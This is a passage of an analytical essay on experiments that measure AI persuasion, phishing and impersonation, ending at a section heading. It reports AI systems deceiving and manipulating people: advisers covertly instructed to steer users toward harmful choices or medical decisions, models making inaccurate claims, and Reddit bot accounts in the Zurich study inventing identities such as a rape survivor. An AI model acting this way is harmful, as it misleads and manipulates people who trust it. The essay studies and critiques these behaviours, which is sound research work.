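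Debriefing is the easiest thing to improve. At UC San Diego Health, people in the untrained group who clicked saw an error message that didn't mention phishing, and they got no explanation later. The hospital had to withhold the explanation during the experiment, but one email to all staff in late 2023, after it ended, would have fixed this without affecting the results. Lain and colleagues didn't debrief participants either, although they and the company took other precautions. The company didn't store the passwords people typed in, and it promised not to use the data to assess anyone's performance. UC San Diego Health also assured staff that failing a test wouldn't affect their jobs.

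### Volunteers or employees

| | Volunteer studies of AI phishing | Company tests |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | People agree to receive emails, but not knowingly to phishing | Management agrees, and staff usually know only that tests happen |
| Realism | Real inboxes, but people may be expecting something from the researchers | An ordinary working day, but the spam filter lets the emails through |
| Sample size | About 100 people, who chose to sign up | Thousands, including people who would never sign up |
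| Message difficulty | Few distinct human or template emails, so one unusual email can decide the result | More emails, but often easy to confuse a change of email with a change in staff |
| What a click means | Could be curiosity or cooperation with a study | Closer to a real mistake, though software can also "click" |

Security software opens links to check them, so the hospital's records initially included visits by Microsoft's scanners. Ho and colleagues removed these by discarding clicks from Microsoft's internet addresses. A few leftover visits hardly matter in a test with thousands of recipients, but two in a group of 26 would add nearly 8 percentage points to the click rate.

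Even a genuine click is only the first of several steps towards a loss. Lain and colleagues found that about 73% of clicks led to a dangerous action, such as typing in a password or enabling a file's built-in programs. Studies that record only clicks, like the two on volunteers, can't measure this share. Click rates also leave out employees who report the email. More than 4,000 of Lain and colleagues' participants reported at least one suspicious email, fast enough for a company to detect a new attack within minutes. Two workplaces with the same click rate could face very different risks if one blocks the attack before most people open the email.

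Company tests are better for measuring a whole workforce, but researchers can compare AI-written with human-written emails without testing everyone. An employer could announce that researchers will sometimes use its phishing tests, let employees opt out of the research, and randomly send the rest either AI-written or human-written emails.

If 100 of 1,000 employees opt out and 10% of the others click, the click rate for the whole workforce could be anywhere between 9% and 19%, depending on what those who opted out would have done. The comparison between AI-written and human-written emails stays fair for the 900 who remain, because the researchers assign the emails after people have opted out.

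## Measuring how far AI changes people's minds

A phishing test can count clicks, but a persuasion experiment has to measure people's opinions. Researchers usually ask participants for their opinions before and after an AI argues with them, then compare the change with that of people who heard no argument.

### The usual design

Most of these experiments take place in online surveys and follow the same steps:

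1. The team recruits people through a website that pays them to take part in studies, such as Prolific.
2. Each person rates how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100.
3. A computer randomly assigns people to a treatment group or a control group.
4. The treatment group talks to a chatbot that the team has told to argue for the statement. The control group has no persuasive conversation.
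5. Everyone rates the statement again.

The effect is the treatment group's average final rating minus the control group's. Suppose the treatment group's average rating moves from 48 to 58 and the control group's from 48 to 50. The treatment group rose by 10 points, but the effect is 58 − 50 = 8 points, because something other than the chatbot caused the control group's 2-point rise. For example, people may answer a question differently the second time they see it.

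Random assignment already makes the groups comparable, so the first rating is not strictly necessary. It makes the estimate more precise, because where people end up depends mostly on where they started. Say ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and each group has 1,000 people. The 95% interval around the effect is then

± 1.96 × 25 × √(2/1000) = ± 2.2 points.

If the first rating explains 64% of the variation in the final one, the remaining standard deviation is 15 points and the interval shrinks to ± 1.3. But someone who gave a rating of 30 ten minutes ago knows that the researchers will see any change.

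An 8-point effect is an average change, not the share of people who changed their minds. Everyone could have moved 8 points, or one person in ten could have moved 80 while the rest didn't move. The second case is much more worrying if the subject is a vaccine, so a team should publish the spread of changes as well as the average.

### Political persuasion on a large scale

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues worked with the UK AI Security Institute to run the largest experiments of this kind. They covered 707 political issues, and the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for a version from August 2024.

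With so many participants, the team could test what makes an AI persuasive:

- Conversation helped a lot. GPT-4.5 moved people 3.6 points more by talking to them than by showing them a 200-word message, an increase of 52%.
- Facts helped too. Models that the team told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.
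- Tailoring arguments to the person added less than half a point on average. In phishing, by contrast, it seems to raise click rates substantially.

The possible harm came from the models' factual claims. The researchers had an AI with web search check 466,769 of them, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 19% of the claims, about 89,000, as more inaccurate than accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Participants had consented to argue about politics, but that consent doesn't obviously extend to being misinformed about it.

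The team could not easily have avoided most of these errors, since they were part of how the models argue. In one condition, however, the researchers told a model to use fabricated information. It made somewhat more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. Testing this once was reasonable because the result matters for regulating AI. Now that the result is known, later teams will find it harder to argue that they need their AI to lie.

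### AI against paid human persuaders

An effect of 12 points doesn't show whether AI persuades better than people do. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people to find out. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who earned money by winning them over. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

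Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5% of the time and the human persuaders 59.9% of the time. Those figures include people who would have given the same answer without any help. The results are easier to interpret as the share of correct answers:

| | With Claude | With a paid human |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 54.3% | 64.6% |
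| Difference | 34 points | 20 points |

Because persuaders were assigned sides at random, the difference is the effect of the side they took. Claude influenced people more than the human persuaders did, mostly because it was better at misleading people. But the human persuaders were other online participants, not professionals, and Claude's influence faded during the quiz, while theirs did not.

The researchers told quiz takers that their partner could be "another human participant or an AI" and that its input "may or may not be helpful". They hid only which kind of partner each person had and which hints were wrong. The experiment couldn't have worked if people had known which hints were wrong, and this is about as little concealment as is possible in a study of deception. The likely harm was also small. Someone might leave believing a false piece of trivia, which a list of answers can correct,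 or earn less because a persuader misled them. Researchers could make up the lost earnings by paying everyone the full bonus at the end.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

The quiz takers knew that their partner might mislead them, but people who ask a chatbot for advice normally assume that it is meant to help. Several teams have tested what happens when it isn't.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people three everyday decisions each. Some people chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine. Others decided how to deal with an emotional problem, such as a fight with a close friend. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that didn't exist or a response that amounted to self-blame. Participants rated the options, talked to an adviser based on GPT-4o for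 at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three advisers. The first tried to help. The second had secret instructions to steer the person towards a particular harmful option, and the third had the same instructions plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

People with the secretly instructed adviser switched to a harmful option in 61% of the product decisions, compared with 28% for those with the helpful adviser. For the emotional decisions, the figures were 42% and 13%. The list of tactics barely changed these rates.

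The size of the effect is uncertain because the reported figures differ. The abstract of the same paper puts the helpful adviser's figure for products at 36% instead of 28%, which would cut the effect from 33 points to about 27. A revised version, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026, reports shifts of up to 38 points for products and 20 for emotional problems, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). The effect is large in every version, but anyone quoting a figure should name the version it comes from.

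The researchers hid the adviser's aim and told participants the study was about personalised AI-assisted decisions. They had to, because revealing that the adviser was working against participants would have changed what the study measured. They also took sensible precautions by excluding people with physical or mental health conditions, having everyone decide on behalf of an imaginary user, and explaining the best option for each decision immediately afterwards. An ethics committee at the University of Hong Kong approved the study.

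The emotional decisions still carried more risk than the product decisions. Someone with low self-esteem who spends ten turns with an AI promoting self-blame may not treat it as a role-play. The researchers had measured everyone's self-esteem beforehand, so they could have given the product decisions to the people with the lowest scores. The two groups would then have been harder to compare, which is a real but modest drawback.

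In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) asked 225 physicians to make diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases from neurocritical care, their own field. Each physician used the same AI model under two sets of instructions, one to steer them towards the correct options and one to steer them towards harmful ones. The share of harmful decisions was 2% under the first set and 49% under the second. More experienced physicians were not clearly less susceptible.

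No patient was at risk during that experiment, but a physician who left with a wrong idea about a treatment could later act on it in a hospital. A panel of experts had agreed on the correct option for each decision, so the researchers had what they needed to correct the physicians on each case. In a study like this, that correction is the most important safeguard.

Telling people in general terms that an AI was biased may not undo its influence. In a study described in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, more than 2,500 people took part in experiments with a writing assistant whose suggestions leaned one way on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. Their opinions moved in the direction of the suggestions, even when they were warned about the bias beforehand, and the shift remained when they were told about it afterwards.

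### Advice decided by a coin flip

Harmful advice is easier to measure in one respect, because the researchers know which answer is wrong. Much professional advice concerns choices with no single right answer. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found a way to measure influence on these choices too in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an October 2026 paper from Anthropic.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes a study that recruited 50 people with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, analysing data from an invented farming cooperative and recommending whether it should expand or end an advisory programme. They had to make four decisions about method. One was whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating cost, and experts could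 defend either answer.

Before each session, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour in each decision. The agent had to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and switch if the data clearly favoured the other option. Participants followed the agent 86% of the time.

Suppose that people choose option A with probability *a* when the agent favours A, and with probability *b* when it favours B. With a fair coin, the share of decisions in which they follow the agent is

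f = (a + (1 − b)) / 2,

so the agent's effect on their choice is

a − b = 2f − 1.

With f = 0.86, the effect is 72 percentage points, which is the paper's main estimate. If nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the agent suggested, the coin flip determined 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, people would have made the same choice whatever the agent suggested, and they agreed with it by chance half the time.

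The coin flip that set the agent's side makes this strong evidence of cause and effect. The researchers also ran the agent without telling it which side to take, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If the analysts had worked with that agent and agreed with it, the researchers couldn't have known whether the analysts followed it or reached the same sensible conclusion on their own. The coin flip makes the agent's advice unrelated to the merits of the options and to the analyst's experience, training or mood, so only the advice can explain a consistent gap between people who heard opposite arguments. The two groups also serve as each other's control, so nobody has to work without an AI.

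Randomizing by coin flip can't make up for a small sample, however. The agent's side in the final recommendation moved people by 17 points, but a gap that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time even if the agent had no effect. In an unplanned analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This suggests that steering the earlier decisions also steers the conclusion, but another team should check it with more people.

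The researchers published their analysis plan after 17 participants had already started. Publishing a plan in advance stops a team from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result. The delay hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, but it matters more for borderline results.

The team did not tell participants that the agent had been instructed to take a side chosen by coin flip. The possible harm was slight, since the cooperative was fictional and the agent told no lies. Still, professionals may be embarrassed to learn that they defended a randomly chosen position as their own reasoning, so the team should make sure that no employer can identify them. The team had to hide the coin flip, because people have no reason to follow advice they know to be random. It was less clearly necessary to hide the possibility of bias, since the team could have tried a general warning on half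 the participants.

### Different numbers for different things

The headline results of these experiments all come in percentage points, but they don't measure the same thing.

| Study | Effect | What the points count |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 12 | Movement on a 0–100 scale of agreement |
| Liu and colleagues | 34 | Difference in the share of correct answers |
| Sabour and colleagues | up to 38 | Difference in the share of people's choices that favoured a harmful option |
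| Barrit and colleagues | 47 | Difference in the share of harmful medical decisions |
| Herdağdelen and colleagues | 72 | Difference in the share of analysts choosing an option |

People have usually held their political opinions for years, while KIberblick notes that many of the analysts probably had no opinion yet when the agent gave its own. The agent stated its view first in 77% of the decisions. The comparison therefore doesn't show that analysts are six times as easy to persuade as voters.

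### Paid attention

People in these surveys have agreed to pay attention, and attention is hard for a real persuader to get. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants a fixed fee once they had completed two turns of conversation, and most stayed much longer, evidently out of interest. But they had come to take a survey, and the researchers had excluded anyone who failed a writing test. Outside a survey, people can ignore a political chatbot, which helps explain why eight weeks of hidden persuasion by Velez and colleagues had so little effect.

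Losing participants partway through can also bias the result. If the people who find a chatbot annoying close the page, only those who like it are left to give a final rating. In Hackenburg's experiments, between 2% and 4% of people left after being assigned to a group, and there were signs that the rate differed between groups. The researchers repeated the analysis assuming those people hadn't changed their minds, and the main findings held.

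### Self-reported opinions

People have nothing at stake when they report their opinion on a slider, and they can move it without becoming any likelier to vote or donate differently. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by recording answers with money at stake, and the Anthropic team did so by recording the choices analysts made in their work.

People are even less reliable at reporting what influenced them. When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision under the adversarial AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. In Sabour's study, 87% of people who made product decisions with the secretly instructed adviser called it helpful. A team that asks participants whether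 the AI influenced them, or whether they trusted it, will therefore underestimate its effect.

### Guessing what the researchers want

Someone who has just heard a chatbot argue for higher taxes can guess that the researchers expect them to become more supportive, and may answer accordingly. The control group heard no argument, so comparing the two groups doesn't remove this demand effect.

Researchers can ask people at the end what they thought the study was about. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that six of the 50 participants in the Anthropic study worked out that it concerned AI's influence on decisions, though none suspected a coin flip. Even if those six had followed the agent every time to please the researchers, the other 44 would still have followed it 84% of the time. Demand effects from guessing the purpose therefore can't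 explain the result, unless many people guessed and didn't say so.

A team can also directly measure how much people change their answers to please researchers by telling a random group which answer it hopes for, without giving any arguments. If that group moves 2 points and the chatbot moves people 10, politeness explains at most a small part of the change. Paying quiz takers for correct answers also helps, since anyone who gives a wrong answer to please a researcher loses the payment.

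### Decay over time

A month after their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so an initial shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4.

One follow-up can't show how the effect changes afterwards. If the effect shrinks by the same proportion every month, about 15% is left after two months and 6% after three. If it falls quickly in the first days and then settles, nearly 40% could last for years. These two patterns have very different implications for an election campaign, and a team needs at least two follow-ups to tell them apart.

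Persuasion can also fade because people learn. The quiz takers' compliance with Claude fell over the ten questions, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to people discovering it was unreliable. Most persuasion experiments include only one conversation, so they can't detect such learning.

### Fictional stakes

Nobody in Sabour's experiment bought a fitness tracker. A real shopper would have a reason to search for reviews and could find that the product didn't exist. The Anthropic analysts were experts in the method but had no farming experience and no farm of their own at risk. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, describes that task as relatively low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them.

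In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI answered more questions but were correct about a third as often as people without it. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised mistakes, people followed the AI less and answered more accurately, but they were still far less willing than people without an AI to say that they didn't know.

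Studies with invented stakes therefore probably overstate the effect. Paying participants for good answers reduces this problem and costs less than a live test. The prize can be informative even if it doesn't match what people would lose in real life. A team can randomly assign participants to three groups and offer them nothing, $1 or $10. If the effect barely falls between $1 and $10, there is less reason to expect it to vanish with larger sums.

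### Participants who use AI themselves

Some people who take online surveys for money have a chatbot answer for them. In a persuasion study, this can mean one AI persuading another. Researchers who linked people's chat histories to their survey submissions in 2026 found AI use in about 1% of the submissions.

Liu and colleagues banned AI tools and threatened to exclude anyone who used them, but some human persuaders might have secretly used one anyway. That would have made the measured gap between Claude and humans, 7.6 points, smaller than the true gap. If 1% of the human persuaders had passed on arguments as good as Claude's, the true gap would be only slightly larger, at 7.7 points. If 10% had done so, it would be 8.5.

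Cheating could be much more common in studies that ask for long written answers or pay for correct ones, because it saves participants more effort or earns them more money. A persuasion study with open conversation requires a lot of typing, so its organisers should estimate the rate of cheating, for instance by recording whether participants paste in their replies, and disclose the recording in the consent form.

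## The covert AI experiment on Reddit

Users of the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion and ask strangers to argue them out of it. The forum has almost 4 million users, which made it attractive to the University of Zurich team that wanted to test AI persuasion outside paid surveys, where participants have agreed to read what a chatbot tells them. In *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers, who withheld their names, argued that earlier studies relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed.

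### From the ethics application to the last comment

In April 2024 the team applied to the ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the project examined whether AI could reduce political polarisation, and one of its four studies involved chatbots in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

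The lead researcher left the university that September. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and handled each new post on the forum in the same way:

1. Software skipped the post if answering it required knowledge of events after December 2023.
2. It randomly assigned the remaining posts to one of three conditions.
3. AI models wrote 16 replies, and another model picked a winner in a knockout tournament.
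4. A researcher checked the winning reply, and one of the team's accounts posted it between 10 minutes and three hours after the original post.

In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the user's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, a version of GPT-4o wrote the replies. The team had trained it on comments that had earned a delta, the forum's mark for a changed view.

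The users did not know they were being profiled. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the profiling instructions given to the model, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and donated their data.

None of the three conditions required the AI to invent a life story, but its accounts often did. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that claimed to be a man who had suffered statutory rape at 15, one that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

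### Why the counts differ

Published accounts of the experiment give several totals, because they count different things.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,783 comments | Everything the researchers reported posting |
| 1,532 comments | The archive that the moderators released, covering 1,515 threads |
| 1,061 posts | Posts the AI had replied to when the researchers wrote up their results |
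| 478 posts | Posts left in the analysis after the researchers dropped those that had since been deleted |

The number of posts in the write-up is low partly because the experiment was still running when the researchers wrote it. Neither the researchers nor Jaidka and Ahmed, who analysed the archive, explain why it has 1,532 comments rather than 1,783. It has about one comment per thread, so it may omit the AI's further replies in a discussion. It also covers 33 accounts, although Jaidka and Ahmed put the total at 34. The higher figure is the better estimate of how much the team posted, but other people can check only the archived comments.

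Reports also differ on the number of accounts. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports that the researchers described 13. 404 Media's first report, copied on the site Administrata, says that Reddit's filters had "shadowbanned" 21 of 34 accounts, hiding their comments from other users without telling the accounts' owners. That would leave 13. The deltas fit this explanation, since the reported 6 to 12 per account could add up to the experiment's total of 137 with 13 accounts but not with 34.

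The filters also undermine the researchers' conclusion that AI botnets could blend in seamlessly. The researchers based this on their report that no user had raised concerns about AI authorship. Users may not have noticed, but Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed them.

### Disclosure

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, revealed their identities and asked to debrief the forum. One moderator told The Atlantic that the researchers seemed surprised by the negative reaction (*The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen*, 2025). The moderators asked the researchers to apologise and not to publish, but they refused. After more than a month of discussion, the moderators told the forum about the experiment themselves on 26 April.

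Users learned of the deception 40 days after the team had admitted it, and someone who received a reply in November learned of it about five months after receiving that reply. The dispute was about publication and did not require delaying disclosure to users.

Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Within days the researchers gave the forum a "full and deeply felt apology", decided not to publish and promised to permanently stop using the data. One of them wrote to Giovanni Spitale, another Zurich scholar, that the team was receiving dozens of death threats. The threats are indefensible and help explain why the researchers stayed anonymous, but their anonymity made it harder for the deceived users to get answers.

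### The two sides

The researchers told the moderators that they had chosen an ethical scenario because the forum's users ask for arguments against their own views. This is a better argument than the importance of the topic, since an unwanted political message in someone's inbox would be more intrusive. But users had asked for arguments under rules that banned undisclosed AI, and they hadn't asked anyone to infer their ethnicity from their old comments.

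The team also argued that users couldn't be told which comments an AI wrote, since someone misusing AI would not announce it. It's true that if users knew, the experiment couldn't measure how they respond to AI that passes for a person. But that doesn't justify the invented identities.

Their third defence was that none of the comments advocated harmful positions and that a team member had reviewed each one. Yet The Atlantic found a comment arguing that the "controlled demolition" conspiracy theory about the 9/11 attacks has some merit. Either the reviewer missed it or the team did not consider it harmful.

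The moderators, who had helped more than a dozen other research teams, objected that this team had manipulated people instead of observing them and had never asked permission. Casey Fiesler, who studies ethics and online communities at the University of Colorado, rejected the claim that the risk was low and pointed to the distress in the users' own replies. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), argued that participants do researchers a service, so researchers owe them information about the risks, even when those are low.

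*A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (Coalition for Independent Technology Research, 2025) lists the marginalised groups whose members the AI impersonated among those wronged. This harm is easy to miss because it reaches people who never visited the forum. An invented Black man who attacks Black Lives Matter misrepresents real people to readers who have no reason to doubt him.

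### What the reviews changed

At first, the university only issued the principal investigator a formal warning. It told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication was "not proportionate" to the importance of the findings. It had a weak basis for calling the risks minimal, since nobody had asked the users.

The University of Zurich later denied responsibility for the experiment. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, it said that the lead researcher had started the study only after leaving the university, and that no Zurich researchers or students were working on it at the time. Yet the researchers wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The committee could only advise, so "approved" overstated its role. The team broke the forum's rules, which the committee had told it to follow, and informed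 none of the participants. Critics writing for the University of Melbourne say the team also never submitted its switch to personalised replies for approval.

When Swissinfo reported on the case, the university was still investigating internally. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but hadn't opened a formal probe, because she first had to establish whether the university or individuals were responsible. The warning is the only formal sanction by the university that these reports mention.

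The university said its ethics committee intended to review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments. Asking the community would be a significant change, because the moderators would have refused this study. Stricter review alone would have done little, because the committee had already given good advice, which the researchers were free to ignore. Reddit said it had refined its tools for detecting fake accounts, which protects users even from researchers who never seek ethics review.

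### What a delta records

Suppose that every user had consented to all of this. The study would still have measured something narrower than changed minds.

A user can award a delta for reconsidering part of a view. The researchers illustrate the system with a real discussion in which a user held that teachers of high-demand subjects should earn more. The user gave one delta to a person who warned of resentment among colleagues, thanking them for pointing out factors the user had ignored, and another to someone who argued for higher pay for all teachers. Neither delta shows that the user abandoned the original view.

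The researchers didn't measure users' opinions before or after they read the AI's comments, and didn't follow up. Because deltas are public, some users may award one out of politeness, while others may change their minds without awarding one. Users also can't award a negative delta, so the researchers couldn't distinguish people whose views the AI hardened from people it left unmoved.

The forum also attracts people who want their views challenged. They are more like the participants in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* who discussed basic income openly with a chatbot than those whose chatbot raised the topic in passing and barely changed their views. Even with a perfect result from r/changemyview, an election official would not know how bots affect people who scroll past an argument.

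### Compared with whom?

The AI earned a delta on 16.8% of posts in the generic condition, 18.0% in the personalised one and 9.0% in the community-aligned one. The human baseline was 2.7%. The researchers concluded from this that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people.

The researchers took some care over the baseline. It includes only direct replies to the original post, which the rules require to challenge the user's view, and it counts a delta earned anywhere in the discussion that follows. They also report that the result holds after accounting for how quickly each comment appeared.

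The 2.7% baseline is the success rate of everyone who chose to reply, including people who wrote only two lines, whereas the AI always posted the best of 16 drafts. Human commenters also choose their posts, which could raise or lower their success rate. They may pick subjects they know well, or they may join many others in replying to people who will never change their minds. The AI was assigned random posts from its pool and skipped questions about recent events, and the researchers don't report whether they removed such posts from the baseline.

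A more demanding comparison used individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised AI had a higher success rate than 99% of them, and than 98% of a subgroup of experts who had earned at least 30 deltas. This is much better evidence than the 2.7%, although those experts were hobbyists who weren't trying to win every exchange. The researchers overstated the result by describing it as close to thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI, because winning deltas on a debate forum falls far short of those thresholds.

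Deleted posts are a more serious problem. The researchers dropped 583 of 1,061 posts, or 55%, because someone had since deleted them. If users who lost interest or took offence were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posts overstate how persuasive the AI was. With three groups of about equal size, the AI earned deltas on roughly 70 of the 478 remaining posts. In the worst case, where it earned none on the deleted posts, its rate across all 1,061 would be 6.6%, still about two and a half times the average commenter's baseline rate, instead of five times.

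The most intrusive part of the experiment, profiling people without their knowledge to personalise the posts, produced no measurable benefit. Personalisation raised the success rate by 1.2 percentage points, but with about 160 posts in each group, the 95% interval runs from about −7 to +10. An experiment of this size could detect only a large effect, and detecting a real difference of 1.2 points would take more than 15,000 posts per group.

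The later paper *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer comparison with humans. It compared AI with professional canvassers, champion debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament over 18,978 conversations. AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could earn £1,000 bonuses. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length, which suggests that much of AI's advantage comes from delivering a lot of information quickly.

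The Zurich team was probably right that AI can out-argue most people, and others have shown it with better evidence. But this doesn't settle how people respond when they believe the AI is a person. The Reddit experiment could have helped answer that question if the AI had argued honestly.

### Arguments mixed with lies

Jaidka and Ahmed had an AI model label the comments in the archive, and it classified 67% as using identity in some way. In 43%, the AI commenter claimed an identity or experience of its own, in 46% it referred to the identity of the person it was answering, and some comments did both. About 65% appealed to first-hand experience, and 75% cited outside sources such as studies or laws. Earlier research on the forum found that most human arguments contained no claim to authority.

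The 43% figure for invented identities is probably more reliable than the 46% figure for targeting. The definition of targeting covers references to the other person's characteristics, but one of the paper's examples counts a comment for mentioning "teenagers" in general, so 46% may overstate how often the AI aimed at the individual user. The 43% includes claims as different as a made-up job and a made-up rape. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels themselves and found no systematic errors. They tested their labels for biased reasoning more thoroughly, with two people judging 400 cases. Their human comparison comes from earlier studies, and they acknowledge that comparing comments within the same threads would be better.

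The write-up doesn't mention the invented identities, so its success rates mix the force of an argument with the force of a lie. If a share *q* of comments included an invented identity, the overall rate is

r = q × r(invented) + (1 − q) × r(honest).

The overall success rate, *r*, is about 14.6%, and the share of comments with an invented identity, *q*, is 0.43 if the archive is typical of the posts in the analysis. If comments without an invented identity did no better than the average human, at 2.7%, those with one must have succeeded about 30% of the time. If the lies made no difference, both rates were 14.6%. The published results are consistent with either possibility and everything in between.

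Matching each comment to its deltas would help show whether the life stories made the AI's comments more persuasive, but it would not settle the question. The AI chose when to tell a life story, and it may have done so on personal subjects where users give deltas more readily. The team could have found out by forbidding first-person claims in a random half of the comments.

### Whether anyone should use the data

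In a statement quoted in BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment*, the moderators argued that publishing the results would encourage further intrusions and that "non-publication of findings is a reasonable consequence". This is a good argument against letting the researchers benefit. A warning won't deter many ambitious people from running a covert study if they can still publish a famous paper.

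However, leaving the paper unpublished makes its main claim harder to check. People still quote the preliminary figures, but nobody outside the team can check how it handled the deleted posts or whether the invented identities mattered. The withheld evidence might have weakened the claim.

The AI's comments are best considered separately from users' responses to them. Jaidka and Ahmed were justified in using the archive of the comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's authorisation. Analysing it gives the original team no publication and requires no further deception. The archive is also a record of the deception, which the write-up left out.

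They treated their work as exempt from ethics review because the posts are public, come from machines and contain no personally identifying information. The last claim is too confident. Many of the comments respond to a particular user's views, some rely on guesses about that user's age or politics, and anyone who finds the thread could link a comment to the user it answers. Before sharing such comments again, researchers should remove passages that describe that user. Public data often get little scrutiny of this kind. Retraction Watch cites a 2021 study that found only 13.9% of papers using Reddit data mentioned a term such as "institutional review board".

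The users' responses and the inferred profiles come from people who never agreed to provide them. The team should delete the profiles, which had little scientific value. An independent group could still use the records of which comments earned deltas to answer a useful question, if the moderators agreed, users could remove their own records first, and the original researchers received no authorship. If the moderators refused, nobody should use the data, since better experiments with volunteers can answer most of the same questions.

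### What the team could have changed

To learn whether unrecognised AI changes minds on a real forum, the team had to hide which comments the AI wrote. It could have changed almost everything else:

- It could have told the AI never to claim a personal identity or experience. The result would then have measured the AI's arguments, and users would have faced one deception instead of several.
- It could have left out the profiles. This would have cost the study one condition, which volunteers who agreed to share their posting history could have tested.
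- With the moderators' agreement, it could have announced that some comments over the next few months would come from AI, and let users opt out. Some users would have grown more suspicious, so the measured effect might have been too low.
- After such an announcement, it could have told each user the truth within days. The forum would already have known about the study, so one user's complaint would have been less likely to end it.
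- It could have paid skilled people to answer randomly chosen posts under the same conditions as the AI. If the AI succeeded on 17% of posts and the people on 10%, about 370 posts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is fewer posts in total than the AI actually answered.
- It could have counted every post, including deleted ones, in the main analysis.
- During the debriefing, it could have asked users what their delta had meant and whether they still held the new view.

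## Measuring whether AI can pass for a person

The Zurich team never asked Reddit users whether they had recognised its AI accounts, but other researchers have tested directly whether people mistake an AI for a human. Such researchers must first decide whom the AI should pass for, because that determines who can be wronged besides the person it deceives.

| The AI passes as | Example | Who else it can wrong |
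|---|---|---|
| Some human | A chatbot with an invented name | Usually nobody directly, though people may start to doubt real strangers |
| A member of a group | An AI that claims to be a nurse or a voter in someone's district | Real members of the group, whom it misrepresents and whom others may stop believing |
| A named individual | A clone of a grandson's voice | The grandson, whose voice and relationships the researchers use |

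The invented trauma survivors on Reddit passed as members of a specific group, while the supporters invented by the AI agent in the AISI incident mostly needed only to pass as human.

A study of cloned voices needs consent from both the listener and the person whose voice is cloned, because the listener can't give permission for someone else's voice. For example, researchers could recruit a grandmother and her grandson together, record a sample of his voice, ask her to judge a set of clips, and delete the clone afterwards. None of the experiments below imitates a named individual, so they provide little evidence about fraud that does.

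### A listening test without deception

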